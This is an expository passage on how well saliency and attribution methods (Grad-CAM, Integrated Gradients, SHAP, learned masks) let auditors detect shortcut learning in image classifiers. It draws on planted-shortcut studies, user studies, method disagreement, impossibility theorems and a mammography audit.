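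They tested gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, comparing maps with SSIM. Their three measures correspond to three situations an auditor might face:

- **Known shortcut:** The auditor looks at the faulty model's map for an image with the tag. The measure compares it with an ideal map that marks only the tag, so higher is better.
- **Unknown shortcut:** The auditor has only clean images. The measure compares the faulty model's maps with a normal model's maps for the same images. A high similarity means that nothing in the maps would alert the auditor.
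- **False alarm:** The image has a tag, but the model ignores it. The measure compares the normal model's map with the faulty model's map, and a variant compares it with the ideal map for the tag. Lower is better.

The table gives the bone-age results, using the ideal-map variant for false alarms. The last column is the known-shortcut measure for the blurred background.

| Method | Known tag | Unknown tag, clean images | False alarm for the tag | Known blur |
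|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

When the tag was present and the model relied on it, all four methods marked it to some extent. They also marked it when the model ignored it, so a bright tag was weak evidence that the model relied on it. For the plain gradient, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 for the faulty model and 0.56 for the normal one. On dog breeds, the normal model's gradient map was closer to the ideal map than the faulty model's, at 0.76 against 0.71.

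As with feature leakage, the model may really be sensitive to the tag in some of these false alarms, since a tag that rarely changes the label can still shift the class scores a little.

None of the methods reliably showed the blur, even in images that contained it. Guided backpropagation, which had marked the tag best, did worst at marking the blur on hand X-rays.

### What people made of the maps

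Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. They told one group about the possible shortcuts and did not tell the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

People who saw only the faulty model's predictions gave the model a median rating of 4, with or without the warning. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median rating of 3 in both groups. The difference was statistically significant only in the group without the warning. The maps may have made people more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so the median doesn't show that they rejected the model.

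Only the group that had received the warning and seen TCAV results rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names, so the user has to think of the shortcut first.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) had earlier found the same gap between maps and judgements. In its training photographs, every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The maps largely agreed with one of two reference maps that marked the background, but people still did not convincingly reject the model.

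A misleading map can also be worse than no map. *Sparks of Explainability* describes a study in which 1,150 people learned to predict a classifier's answers. Those who saw maps that were uninformative about the classifier predicted its answers less accurately than those who saw no maps.

### What a similarity of 0.37 means

The faulty and normal models had quite different gradient maps on clean images, even though these images had no tag, so the result is less damning than it first looks. The maps had an SSIM of 0.37. By the rule of thumb that Adebayo and colleagues use, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and anything above 0.75 is high.

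An auditor may still be unable to use that difference, because there is usually only one model to inspect and no normal version to compare it with. Two sound networks that start from different random weights may also have different maps, so a difference alone isn't evidence of a fault.

SSIM values are also hard to interpret. Two blank patches have an SSIM of 1, so two mostly dark maps can have a high SSIM even if their few bright spots are in different places. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* with two sets of artificial heat maps. One set was ideal for revealing a planted stripe, and the other was pure noise. On the clean-image measure, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996, so the measure did not distinguish between them.

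Cardozo and colleagues tested whether a program could learn to recognise faulty models from their maps. They planted shortcuts in two datasets of simple shapes, using a square, a stripe or image-wide noise. For each shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks from different random weights and made Integrated Gradients maps for them. They then trained a second classifier to tell the two kinds apart using maps from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

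On the 3dshapes dataset, accuracy was between 98% and 100%. It was just as high for clean images from classes that had never had the shortcut, although the maps for these images showed no obvious sign that a person could use. On the dSprites dataset, overall accuracy was 72% to 83%, but only 59% to 69% for clean images from unaffected classes.

The maps therefore contained information about the fault, and random variation between networks cannot explain this, because all the networks had different starting weights. But the program had learned from dozens of networks with exactly the shortcut it was looking for, and an auditor with one network and an unknown shortcut has no such examples. The study leaves open how to extract the information when nobody knows what the shortcut is.

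### Tests that include Grad-CAM and removal methods

Adebayo and colleagues tested only gradient methods among the heat maps, so their results do not show whether the other two families can expose an unknown shortcut. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM and two removal methods, LIME and SHAP, along with the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

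Zhou and colleagues' design also makes it more certain what the classifier uses. When they trained a network on the bird and dog photographs from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, it could classify accurately from either the animals alone or the backgrounds alone, so a map that marked the animal was not necessarily wrong. To remove this ambiguity, they took pairs of similar bird species, shuffled the labels at random, and then added an artefact to every image with one of the two labels. The birds no longer predicted the label, so a network with high accuracy had to be using the artefact.

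They trained 100 networks with five kinds of artefact: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, and changes in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all the heat should have fallen in the region where the artefact could appear, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its heat in regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have put 40% there. As the networks learned to rely on the artefact during training, the share of heat on it rose clearly only in SHAP maps of networks trained with the watermark.

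The methods often marked a watermark better when it was present than when its absence decided the class. A network can learn "watermark means class 1, otherwise class 2", in which case the correct map for a class 2 image would mark the empty corner where the watermark would have been. Removal methods have particular difficulty with this, because covering a region can hide a watermark but is unlikely to create one. An auditor who looks only at images without the watermark may therefore see nothing unusual, even if the classifier depends on it entirely.

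Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, used a more realistic task, detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the positive training images. For each map, they measured what share of the artefact's pixels were among the hottest 10%. They counted only images in which adding or removing the artefact changed the predicted label, so they knew it had affected those decisions.

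On a ResNet-50, SHAP found the tag extremely well but struggled with the bright lines. SHAP covers whole segments of the image, and Sun and colleagues suggest that a small tag is more likely to fit inside one. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did poorly. Guided backpropagation marked the artefacts about equally whether or not the classifier relied on them, consistent with the false alarms in the 2022 study.

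Grad-CAM may have done poorly because its grid is coarse, so the enlarged map can highlight the area beside a small tag instead of the tag itself. Its usual error, which comes from averaging the gradient, does not explain the result, because that averaging is harmless in a standard ResNet-50. Sun and colleagues also used default settings throughout, so careful tuning might have improved some of the methods.

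Attri-Net, a classifier designed to make its decisions from readable maps, had the best overall result. It was the only method that marked the bright lines in a way people could understand. But an auditor can't use it to examine an existing ResNet, because it is a different classifier and may use different evidence.

SHAP's success with tags is encouraging for learned masks, which also work by removing parts of the image. But neither Sun and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested learned masks. The best evidence for them is still the spoon that a mask marked in a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce". That spoon was not planted as a test, so the example can't be used to estimate how often masks succeed.

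### Looking at many maps instead of a few

A map can highlight a tag only if the image contains one, so an auditor's chances of finding the shortcut depend on which images they inspect. If a fifth of a class's images have a tag, as in the horse pictures, there is about an 89% chance that ten random images from the class will include at least one tagged image. If only 1% have the tag, the chance is about 10%.

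Images that go against the usual pattern are especially informative. *ViG-Bias* (2024) measured how much the Grad-CAM maps of a classifier trained to recognise blond hair overlapped with the face. The overlap was significantly higher in images that went against the bias. An auditor may therefore find a shortcut sooner by looking at mistakes first than by looking at typical images.

Several methods from 2025 combine maps from a whole dataset. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into meaningful segments, such as a bird or a patch of grass, and tabulates the average heat for each. The tables revealed shortcuts even when they appeared in only a small share of the images. The auditor doesn't have to name the shortcut beforehand, but the segmentation program has to separate it from the rest of the image, which it probably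 could not do for a blur over the whole picture.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for locating shortcuts that people cannot see, such as signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan.

1. Train two networks beside the one under audit. One does the same task but learns from data in which the disease is equally common in both sexes, and the other predicts the patient's sex.
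2. Make heat maps for all three, divide the images into regions and rank the regions by their average heat.
3. Combine the rankings over the whole test set, usually by taking the median rank of each region.
4. Check whether the audited network's ranking resembles that of the sex predictor more than the balanced network's does.

Achara and colleagues report that the results are stable across training runs and can distinguish localised shortcuts from diffuse ones. The auditor has to suspect that sex is a shortcut and have labels for it, but does not need to know what it looks like in a scan. The method is correlational, because two networks can rank the same region highly for different reasons. *Attention IoU* (2025) similarly compares the map for a target label with the map for a suspected confounder.

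An auditor can also trace a mistake back to the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) looks for the training images that did most to cause a wrong prediction and marks the responsible pixels in them. In a test on small photographs with a planted patch, a network that had learned the shortcut increasingly misclassified ships with the patch as dogs. A marked patch in a training picture of a dog is more useful to the auditor than one on a misclassified ship, because it also shows where the network learned the association.

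### Tag, texture and blur

The table summarises what each family of methods can show for three kinds of shortcut. "Tested" means that the planted-shortcut studies checked the statement, and "inferred" means that it follows from how the method works but those studies did not check it.

| Family | Small tag | Diffuse texture | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM and Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM was poor at marking tags on chest X-rays (tested) | Can mark the textured area, but not whether texture or shape mattered (inferred) | Grad-CAM did not reliably mark artefacts that included regional blur (tested); blur everywhere leaves no particular place to mark (inferred) |
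| Gradient saliency | Marks a visible tag, but often also one that the model ignores (tested) | Can show scattered sensitivity without identifying the texture (inferred) | Did not reliably mark a blurred background (tested) |
| Learned masks | Deletion should find a decisive tag unless it is too small for the mask's grid (inferred); SHAP, a related method, did well (tested) | A small preserved patch can show that the outline is unnecessary (inferred) | The result should depend heavily on the fill (inferred) |

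When the shortcut is a texture, the preservation game has an advantage over the other methods. Suppose a classifier recognises elephants by their skin, and any patch of skin covering 5% of the image is enough. A deletion mask would have to cover nearly all the skin. A preservation mask could keep one patch with no trunk, ears or outline, and the auditor would see that the classifier still outputs "elephant". This would show that skin alone is enough, but not that the classifier ignores shape in the full photograph.

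A mask that replaces removed regions with blur can miss a shortcut that is itself blur. Suppose a classifier recognises a class only by its blurred background. Blurring the background again removes almost no evidence, so the deletion game identifies no region. In the preservation game, a completely blurred image keeps the original label, so the best mask is empty. With noise as the fill, removing the background would destroy the blur and might change the decision. It would be a useful clue if the mask were empty when the fill is blur and marked the background when the fill is noise, but the auditor would still have to work out that the classifier relied on the background's sharpness rather than its content.

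When the shortcut is blur or a change in contrast across the whole image, even a perfectly faithful map reveals little, because the evidence is everywhere. Software that stretches the map's values over the full colour scale can also make small random differences between regions look important.

Such shortcuts occur in real data, and there are more direct ways to look for them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks each trained to detect one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a sharpness detector can separate positive X-rays from negative ones, sharpness predicts the label in that dataset. This method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. The test shows that a shortcut is available, and the auditor can then sharpen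 or blur some images to see whether a particular classifier uses it.

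## What an auditor can conclude when the maps disagree

An auditor who explains one decision with several methods will often get different maps. This happened in the four-cell classifier without any error, because the methods differed in the quantity they measured, the kind of mask, the baseline and the output they explained. In a real network, maps also differ because of mistakes, and the auditor has to distinguish those differences from the ones that come from the choice of method.

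### How much methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at three American companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. When comparing explanations, the data scientists looked mainly at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought that the raw values of different methods were not comparable.

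When Krishna and colleagues compared explanations of a ResNet-18's decisions on 1,449 photographs, the disagreement between methods ranged from slight to almost total. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, ranked each image's segments, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The gradient methods ranked individual pixels, and the rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

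Neither number is a general rate of disagreement. LIME and KernelSHAP should be expected to agree, since both fit a simple model to the classifier's output on images with some segments removed. Comparing pixel rankings is a much stricter test, because two maps can put most of their heat on the same dog and still rank the pixels inside it, and the thousands of nearly blank pixels around it, quite differently.

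On a table of criminal defendants with seven features each, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs consistently agreed less. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two estimate contributions. The pattern held for both logistic regression and a neural network, so much of the disagreement came from what the methods measure rather than from the model's complexity.

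Krishna and colleagues tested neither class activation mapping nor learned masks. Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, included two methods from the CAM family in a study of classifiers that detect malaria in photographs of blood cells. They compared Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, and Integrated Gradients with SHAP, by drawing maps of where each pair agreed and disagreed. After rescaling both heat maps, S_A and S_B, to run from 0 to 1, they marked a pixel as follows:

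- Disagreement: |S_A − S_B| > μ_D + σ_D
- Agreement: S_A > μ_A + σ_A and S_B > μ_B + σ_B

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the image, and D is the map of absolute differences.

In the study's examples, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM disagreed over large connected regions. On EfficientNet-B0, these regions lay near the parasite's outer boundary, and the two methods agreed on its centre. On ResNet-18, the disagreement was mostly inside the parasite. For Integrated Gradients and SHAP, both agreement and disagreement appeared as scattered dots. The study's version of SHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, so these two methods differ mainly in the choice of baseline.

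These maps show where two methods disagree, but they are a poor guide to how much. The disagreement threshold is relative to the average difference, so even two nearly identical maps will have some pixels above it. Some agreement also arises by chance. If 16% of the pixels exceed the threshold in each of two unrelated maps, about 2.6% will exceed it in both, or about 1,300 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. The scattered agreement between Integrated Gradients and SHAP could therefore mean very little.

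Kanamugire and Djoumessi also ran insertion and deletion tests on 100 images, and all four methods beat a random ordering on all three convolutional networks. Two maps can evidently disagree about an infected cell while both carry some information about the classifier.

### How practitioners choose

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations chosen for strong disagreement and asked which one they would rely on. The participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition.

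Intuition is a bad way to choose between conflicting maps in an audit, because an auditor who prefers the more sensible-looking map will tend to discard the one that shows an unexpected shortcut.

Krishna and colleagues report in their introduction that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements. That figure represents 12 of the 14 people who said they met disagreement in their own work. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules such as picking a favourite method, five described no way of resolving the disagreement, and two proposed a measure such as fidelity to the model. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but it suggests that no standard procedure was in use.

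### Is one of the maps wrong?

Krishna and colleagues suspect that many of the explanations are false. They argue that as a model becomes more complex, it becomes harder for each method to produce the true explanation, and the methods may then produce "differently false explanations". In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) respond by training the model so that its explanations agree more, and they treat the amount of disagreement as an adjustable setting.

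Retraining a classifier so that its maps agree does not help someone who has to audit the existing classifier, because the retrained one may use different evidence. Agreement between two methods after such training is also weak evidence that either is right, because the training objective rewarded agreement.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes the opposite view. Methods that compute different quantities should be expected to differ, so a conflict between, say, gradient saliency and KernelSHAP proves nothing by itself. The paper proposes a protocol with four steps:

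1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, such as pixels or segments.
2. Compare their baselines and their definitions of a missing feature. One method may insert fixed content and another content that is plausible given the rest of the image.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that has a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on the previous points.

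The third step can matter as much as the others. The paper uses the function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x), which rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1, so Integrated Gradients should give x a value of 0.993. Approximating the integral with five gradients, one at the end of each fifth of the path, gives 0.58, while using 100 gives 0.97. Two auditors could disagree about this input just because they used different numbers of gradients.

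When a classifier labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia" rather than "healthy", CAM might mark the lung while Integrated Gradients marks a hospital tag. The auditor can recompute both maps for the difference between the two class scores, then add up the signed Integrated Gradients pixel values within each CAM cell. Integrated Gradients also depends on a baseline image, which CAM doesn't use. A black baseline may exaggerate a white tag, because white pixels differ from it the most, so the auditor tries other baselines. Finally, the auditor checks that the Integrated Gradients values add up to the change in the score difference between the baseline and the X-ray.

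If the maps still disagree, both may be correct. Information from the tag could have reached a feature-map cell over the lung because the cell's receptive field includes the tag. CAM would then highlight the lung, where the information ended up, while Integrated Gradients would highlight the tag, where it entered. Covering the tag and rerunning the classifier would show whether the decision depends on the tag, which neither map can establish.

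The protocol is good at removing false alarms, but it does not show which map is wrong. CAM and gradient saliency give opposite answers for the four-cell classifier even when they explain the same output, and both are right. Elsewhere the paper sets a stricter condition, treating disagreement as informative only if the methods also share a path and a distribution of perturbations. Taken literally, that would rule out almost every comparison between families of methods.

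When two methods in the same family are meant to estimate the same thing and their maps disagree, an auditor can reasonably conclude that at least one is wrong. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, for example, are both meant to show which cells of the last layer support the class. In the earlier two-cell example they returned (3, 5) and (6, 0), and multiplying out the weights showed that Grad-CAM was wrong. When the methods come from different families, a disagreement usually isn't enough to conclude that either is wrong.

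### Stability belongs to a model and a method together

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue from disagreement between maps that developers who present stable heat maps as a virtue of their classifier are saying little unless they name the method or show that the stability holds across several methods.

Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They froze the pretrained layers for the first ten passes through the data, then let training change them too. For each network, they compared a heat map from late in the first phase with one from late in the second. They kept the pixels above 0.2 in each map and divided the area the two regions shared by the area they covered together. To exclude changes that came from correcting mistakes, they used only the 2,430 images that all three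 networks classified correctly at both times.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap fell from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. Only the top two places swapped, and ResNet50V2 came last with both methods. But if the ranking can change between two methods from the CAM family, a claim based on one of them should not extend to gradient saliency or masks.

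Part of the difference may come from the size of the highlighted regions. Two unrelated regions that each cover 60% of an image have an expected overlap (intersection over union) of about 0.43, while two that each cover 20% have about 0.11. A method that draws broad maps can therefore look more stable just because its regions are larger.

Elangovan and Ting recommend that regulators require developers of medical devices to specify the attribution method, and that hospitals prefer networks whose stability does not depend on the method chosen. The requirement follows from their results, but the preference is harder to justify. The second phase of training changed the network's weights, and if it also changed the evidence the network used, a faithful map should have changed too.

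### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* examines what a feature's value on a map lets a user infer about how the classifier responds when that feature changes. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its values add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if, for a model that is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, it gives each feature the value it would get from its own function alone.

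One pixel is enough to see the problem. Let its value be 1 and the baseline 0, and consider two classifiers:

- Classifier A: f(x) = x
- Classifier B: f(x) = 1.5x up to x = 0.8, and 2 − x above that

A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual pixel value, so every complete method must give the pixel a value of 1 in both cases. Yet making the pixel slightly brighter raises A's output and lowers B's.

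The general proof does the same for a chosen feature of a larger model. For any value on the map and any behaviour near the actual image, it constructs a classifier that has both. The proof requires that the baseline lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the class of models include certain piecewise linear functions, as the class of ordinary ReLU networks does.

The main theorem states the consequence as a limit on guessing. Suppose a user sees only the feature's value and has to decide which of two behaviours the classifier has. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all classifiers with one behaviour, and sensitivity the lowest over all classifiers with the other. Then

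specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 for both. No rule for reading the map can guarantee a better trade-off.

This is a worst-case result, and training might produce only classifiers for which the maps are informative. The paper therefore also tests networks trained on three standard image datasets. The experiments changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and measured whether the maps predicted the direction or size of the effect. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as random guessing. These experiments have limited practical weight because an auditor seldom cares about one pixel, but the theorems extend to groups of features, such as the pixels of a tag.

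The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient. The gradient is 1 for classifier A and −1 for classifier B, so it distinguishes them as long as the map keeps the sign. The paper proves that the gradient reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. That guarantee does not cover larger changes, which is consistent with the gradient's poor results in the image experiments.

The theorems do not directly cover CAM, which divides the score among cells inside the network and has no baseline image. But CAM has the same limitation in the one-pixel example. Classifier B can be written as a network with two feature maps, f(x) = 1.5 ReLU(x) − 2.5 ReLU(x − 0.8). At x = 1, CAM gives the cell 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, the same value as for classifier A. This value is the correct contribution, but it does not determine how a small change in the pixel would affect the score.

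Learned masks also fall outside the theorems, because their values do not have to add up to a particular total. The paper lists Fong and Vedaldi's method among those that have done better in practice on many tasks, but notes that nobody has proved when such methods are reliable. A mask that fills the pixel with 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0 for both classifiers. This shows the effect of that edit, but not what would happen if someone brightened the pixel.

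The paper's guaranteed alternative is to run the classifier on many changed images. Suppose the output can never change by more than the input does, and the auditor wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in a feature can move the output by 1%. If they can, five random changes to a single pixel will detect it with a probability above 90%. A watermark of ten pixels that vary separately requires roughly 20,000 changes. An auditor who already suspects the watermark can use far fewer tests by removing it as a whole, but this shows only the effect of removal.

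*Local Additive Feature Attribution* misreads the theorems as showing that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable. In the construction behind the main theorem, all complete and linear methods give the chosen feature the same value, and that value is uninformative about the behaviour in question.

### From chest X-rays to mammograms

Radiologists can outline disease on medical images, which provides a reference that most photographs lack. According to Elangovan and Ting, in 2022 Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, with radiologists on chest X-rays. All seven were significantly worse than the radiologists at locating the findings, by margins that varied with the disease.

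That comparison measured localisation, so it could not show whether the maps had failed or the classifiers had used something other than the disease. A later audit of mammograms was designed to distinguish these two explanations.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tested whether heat maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts, where white tissue can hide white lesions. The audit used 1,345 X-ray views with malignant lesions from 751 patients. It covered three kinds of convolutional network (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T) and made heat maps for each classifier only from patients excluded from its training. The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, and occlusion with a blurred window 12.5 mm wide.

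Occlusion is a relative of learned masks, not the same method, so the audit gives only indirect evidence about masks.

Grad-CAM's highest point fell on or within 5 mm of the lesion in 44% of views of dense breasts and 58% of other views. A random point would have landed that close slightly more often in the dense breasts, so chance does not explain the gap.

Jaheen also used a measure called energy lift, which compares the average heat per pixel inside the lesion with that in the rest of the breast:

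energy lift = log₂(average heat in the lesion / average heat elsewhere)

Energy lift rises by one bit each time the ratio of a lesion's share of the heat to its share of the breast's area doubles. If a lesion covers 2% of the breast and receives 10% of the heat, its energy lift is about 2.3 bits. A uniform map scores 0 for a lesion of any size. The table lists the gaps in energy lift, which are negative where the maps were worse in dense breasts.

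| Method | No adjustment | Same adjustment for all methods | Separate adjustment for each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 | −0.19 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 | −0.24 |

The adjustments account for case mix, the differences in the kinds of lesions and images between the two groups. Clusters of calcium specks made up 59% of the lesions in dense breasts and 32% in the others, and these clusters scored 1.81 bits lower than solid lumps. This alone would lower the average for dense breasts by about half a bit.

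With the same adjustment for all three methods, only occlusion kept a statistically significant gap. This difference may come from the adjustment, which assumes that calcifications lower every method's score by the same number of bits, so it isn't enough to conclude that occlusion is less fair to women with dense breasts than the other two methods. If calcifications lower occlusion's score more and Integrated Gradients' score less, a shared adjustment removes too little of occlusion's gap and too much of Integrated Gradients' gap, which is consistent with the middle column.

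A statistical test favoured separate adjustments. With these, all three gaps were about −0.2 bits, none was significant, and they did not differ detectably from one another. Jaheen added this analysis after the main one, so it is exploratory, but it removes most of the reason to single out occlusion.

The original occlusion gap was also concentrated in EfficientNet, at −1.19 bits, compared with −0.52 for ConvNeXt and −0.07 for ResNet-50. This fits Elangovan and Ting's argument that a result applies only to a particular combination of model and method. A result may not even hold across training runs of the same network, because when Jaheen retrained the classifiers from different random starts, Grad-CAM's gaps varied as much between runs as between kinds of network.

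Adjusting for lesion type could also remove part of density's real effect on the maps. Dense tissue may hide lumps more than it hides calcifications, so that radiologists find fewer lumps there. Lesion type would then be one way that density affects the maps. When Jaheen adjusted only for factors that density could not have caused, Grad-CAM's gap was −0.51 bits. Whatever the statistical explanation, the women with dense breasts received worse maps.

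Three controls help locate the cause. The simplest is a map made from the image alone. It subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the image from a lightly blurred one, which highlights small spots that stand out. This map scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so part of the problem is that lesions there are harder to see. All three methods had larger unadjusted gaps than this map, but only occlusion's excess was significant after correction for multiple tests.

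In another control, Jaheen replaced the learned weights with random ones. The density gap disappeared for Grad-CAM on all the networks and for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, the only network on which Jaheen tried it. In these cases, the gap depended on something the network had learned.

The most useful control for an auditor tests the classifier directly. Jaheen filled in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and measured how far the malignancy score dropped. He then subtracted the average drop after filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast, which helps cancel the effect of the artificial fill. The remaining drop was smaller in dense breasts, with or without adjustment for case mix, so the classifiers relied less on the lesion in those breasts. A faithful map should therefore have shown less heat on it.

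A ROAD test gave the maps some support. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the hottest pixels first lowered the score more than removing the coldest first. The test is easy to pass, but passing it makes it less likely that the maps were unrelated to the classifiers' decisions. The networks were also less accurate in dense breasts, so some apparent faults in the explanations were probably faults in the classifiers.

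The audit used digitised films in which a radiologist had already found every lesion, so it does not cover cancers that dense tissue hid completely. It also did not apply the matching protocol to baselines. All three methods explained the same output, but Integrated Gradients used black as its baseline while occlusion used blur. Because dense tissue is white, and so differs strongly from black, the black baseline may have shifted some of the heat from the lesion to the dense tissue.

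### What agreement is worth

Kanamugire and Djoumessi treat agreement between two methods as stronger evidence that a region is important. That is reasonable only if the methods would not make the same mistake. Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM both marked the unused cell in the earlier example because both give a whole feature map one weight. LIME and KernelSHAP can agree closely on an image when black patches have misled the classifier, since both depend on its response to those patches. In the planted-shortcut study, all four gradient methods marked a tag even when the model did not use it.

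To use invented numbers, suppose an auditor thinks a classifier is equally likely to use a tag or not. One kind of map marks the tag for 80% of classifiers that use it and 60% of those that do not. If the map marks the tag, the probability that the classifier uses it rises from 50% to 57%. If a second method with the same rates also marks the tag, the probability rises to 64% when the two methods' errors are independent, but stays at 57% when they always make the same errors.

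Suppose that covering the tag changes the label for 90% of classifiers that use it and 5% of those that do not. If the label changes, the probability that the classifier uses the tag rises from 57% to 96%, provided that this test's errors are independent of the map's. A third or fourth heat map would be unlikely to raise it as much.

Agreement between families is stronger evidence than agreement within one, because their usual errors differ. Averaging gradients over a feature map can distort a Grad-CAM map, and an unnatural fill can distort a learned mask, but neither fault affects both families. If CAM and masks found with two different fills all mark the tag, none of these faults alone explains the result. But if every image the auditor inspects lacks the tag, all the maps may agree on the lung and miss the shortcut.

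People can also make heat maps deliberately misleading, so a reassuring map is weak evidence when someone has a motive to deceive the auditor.
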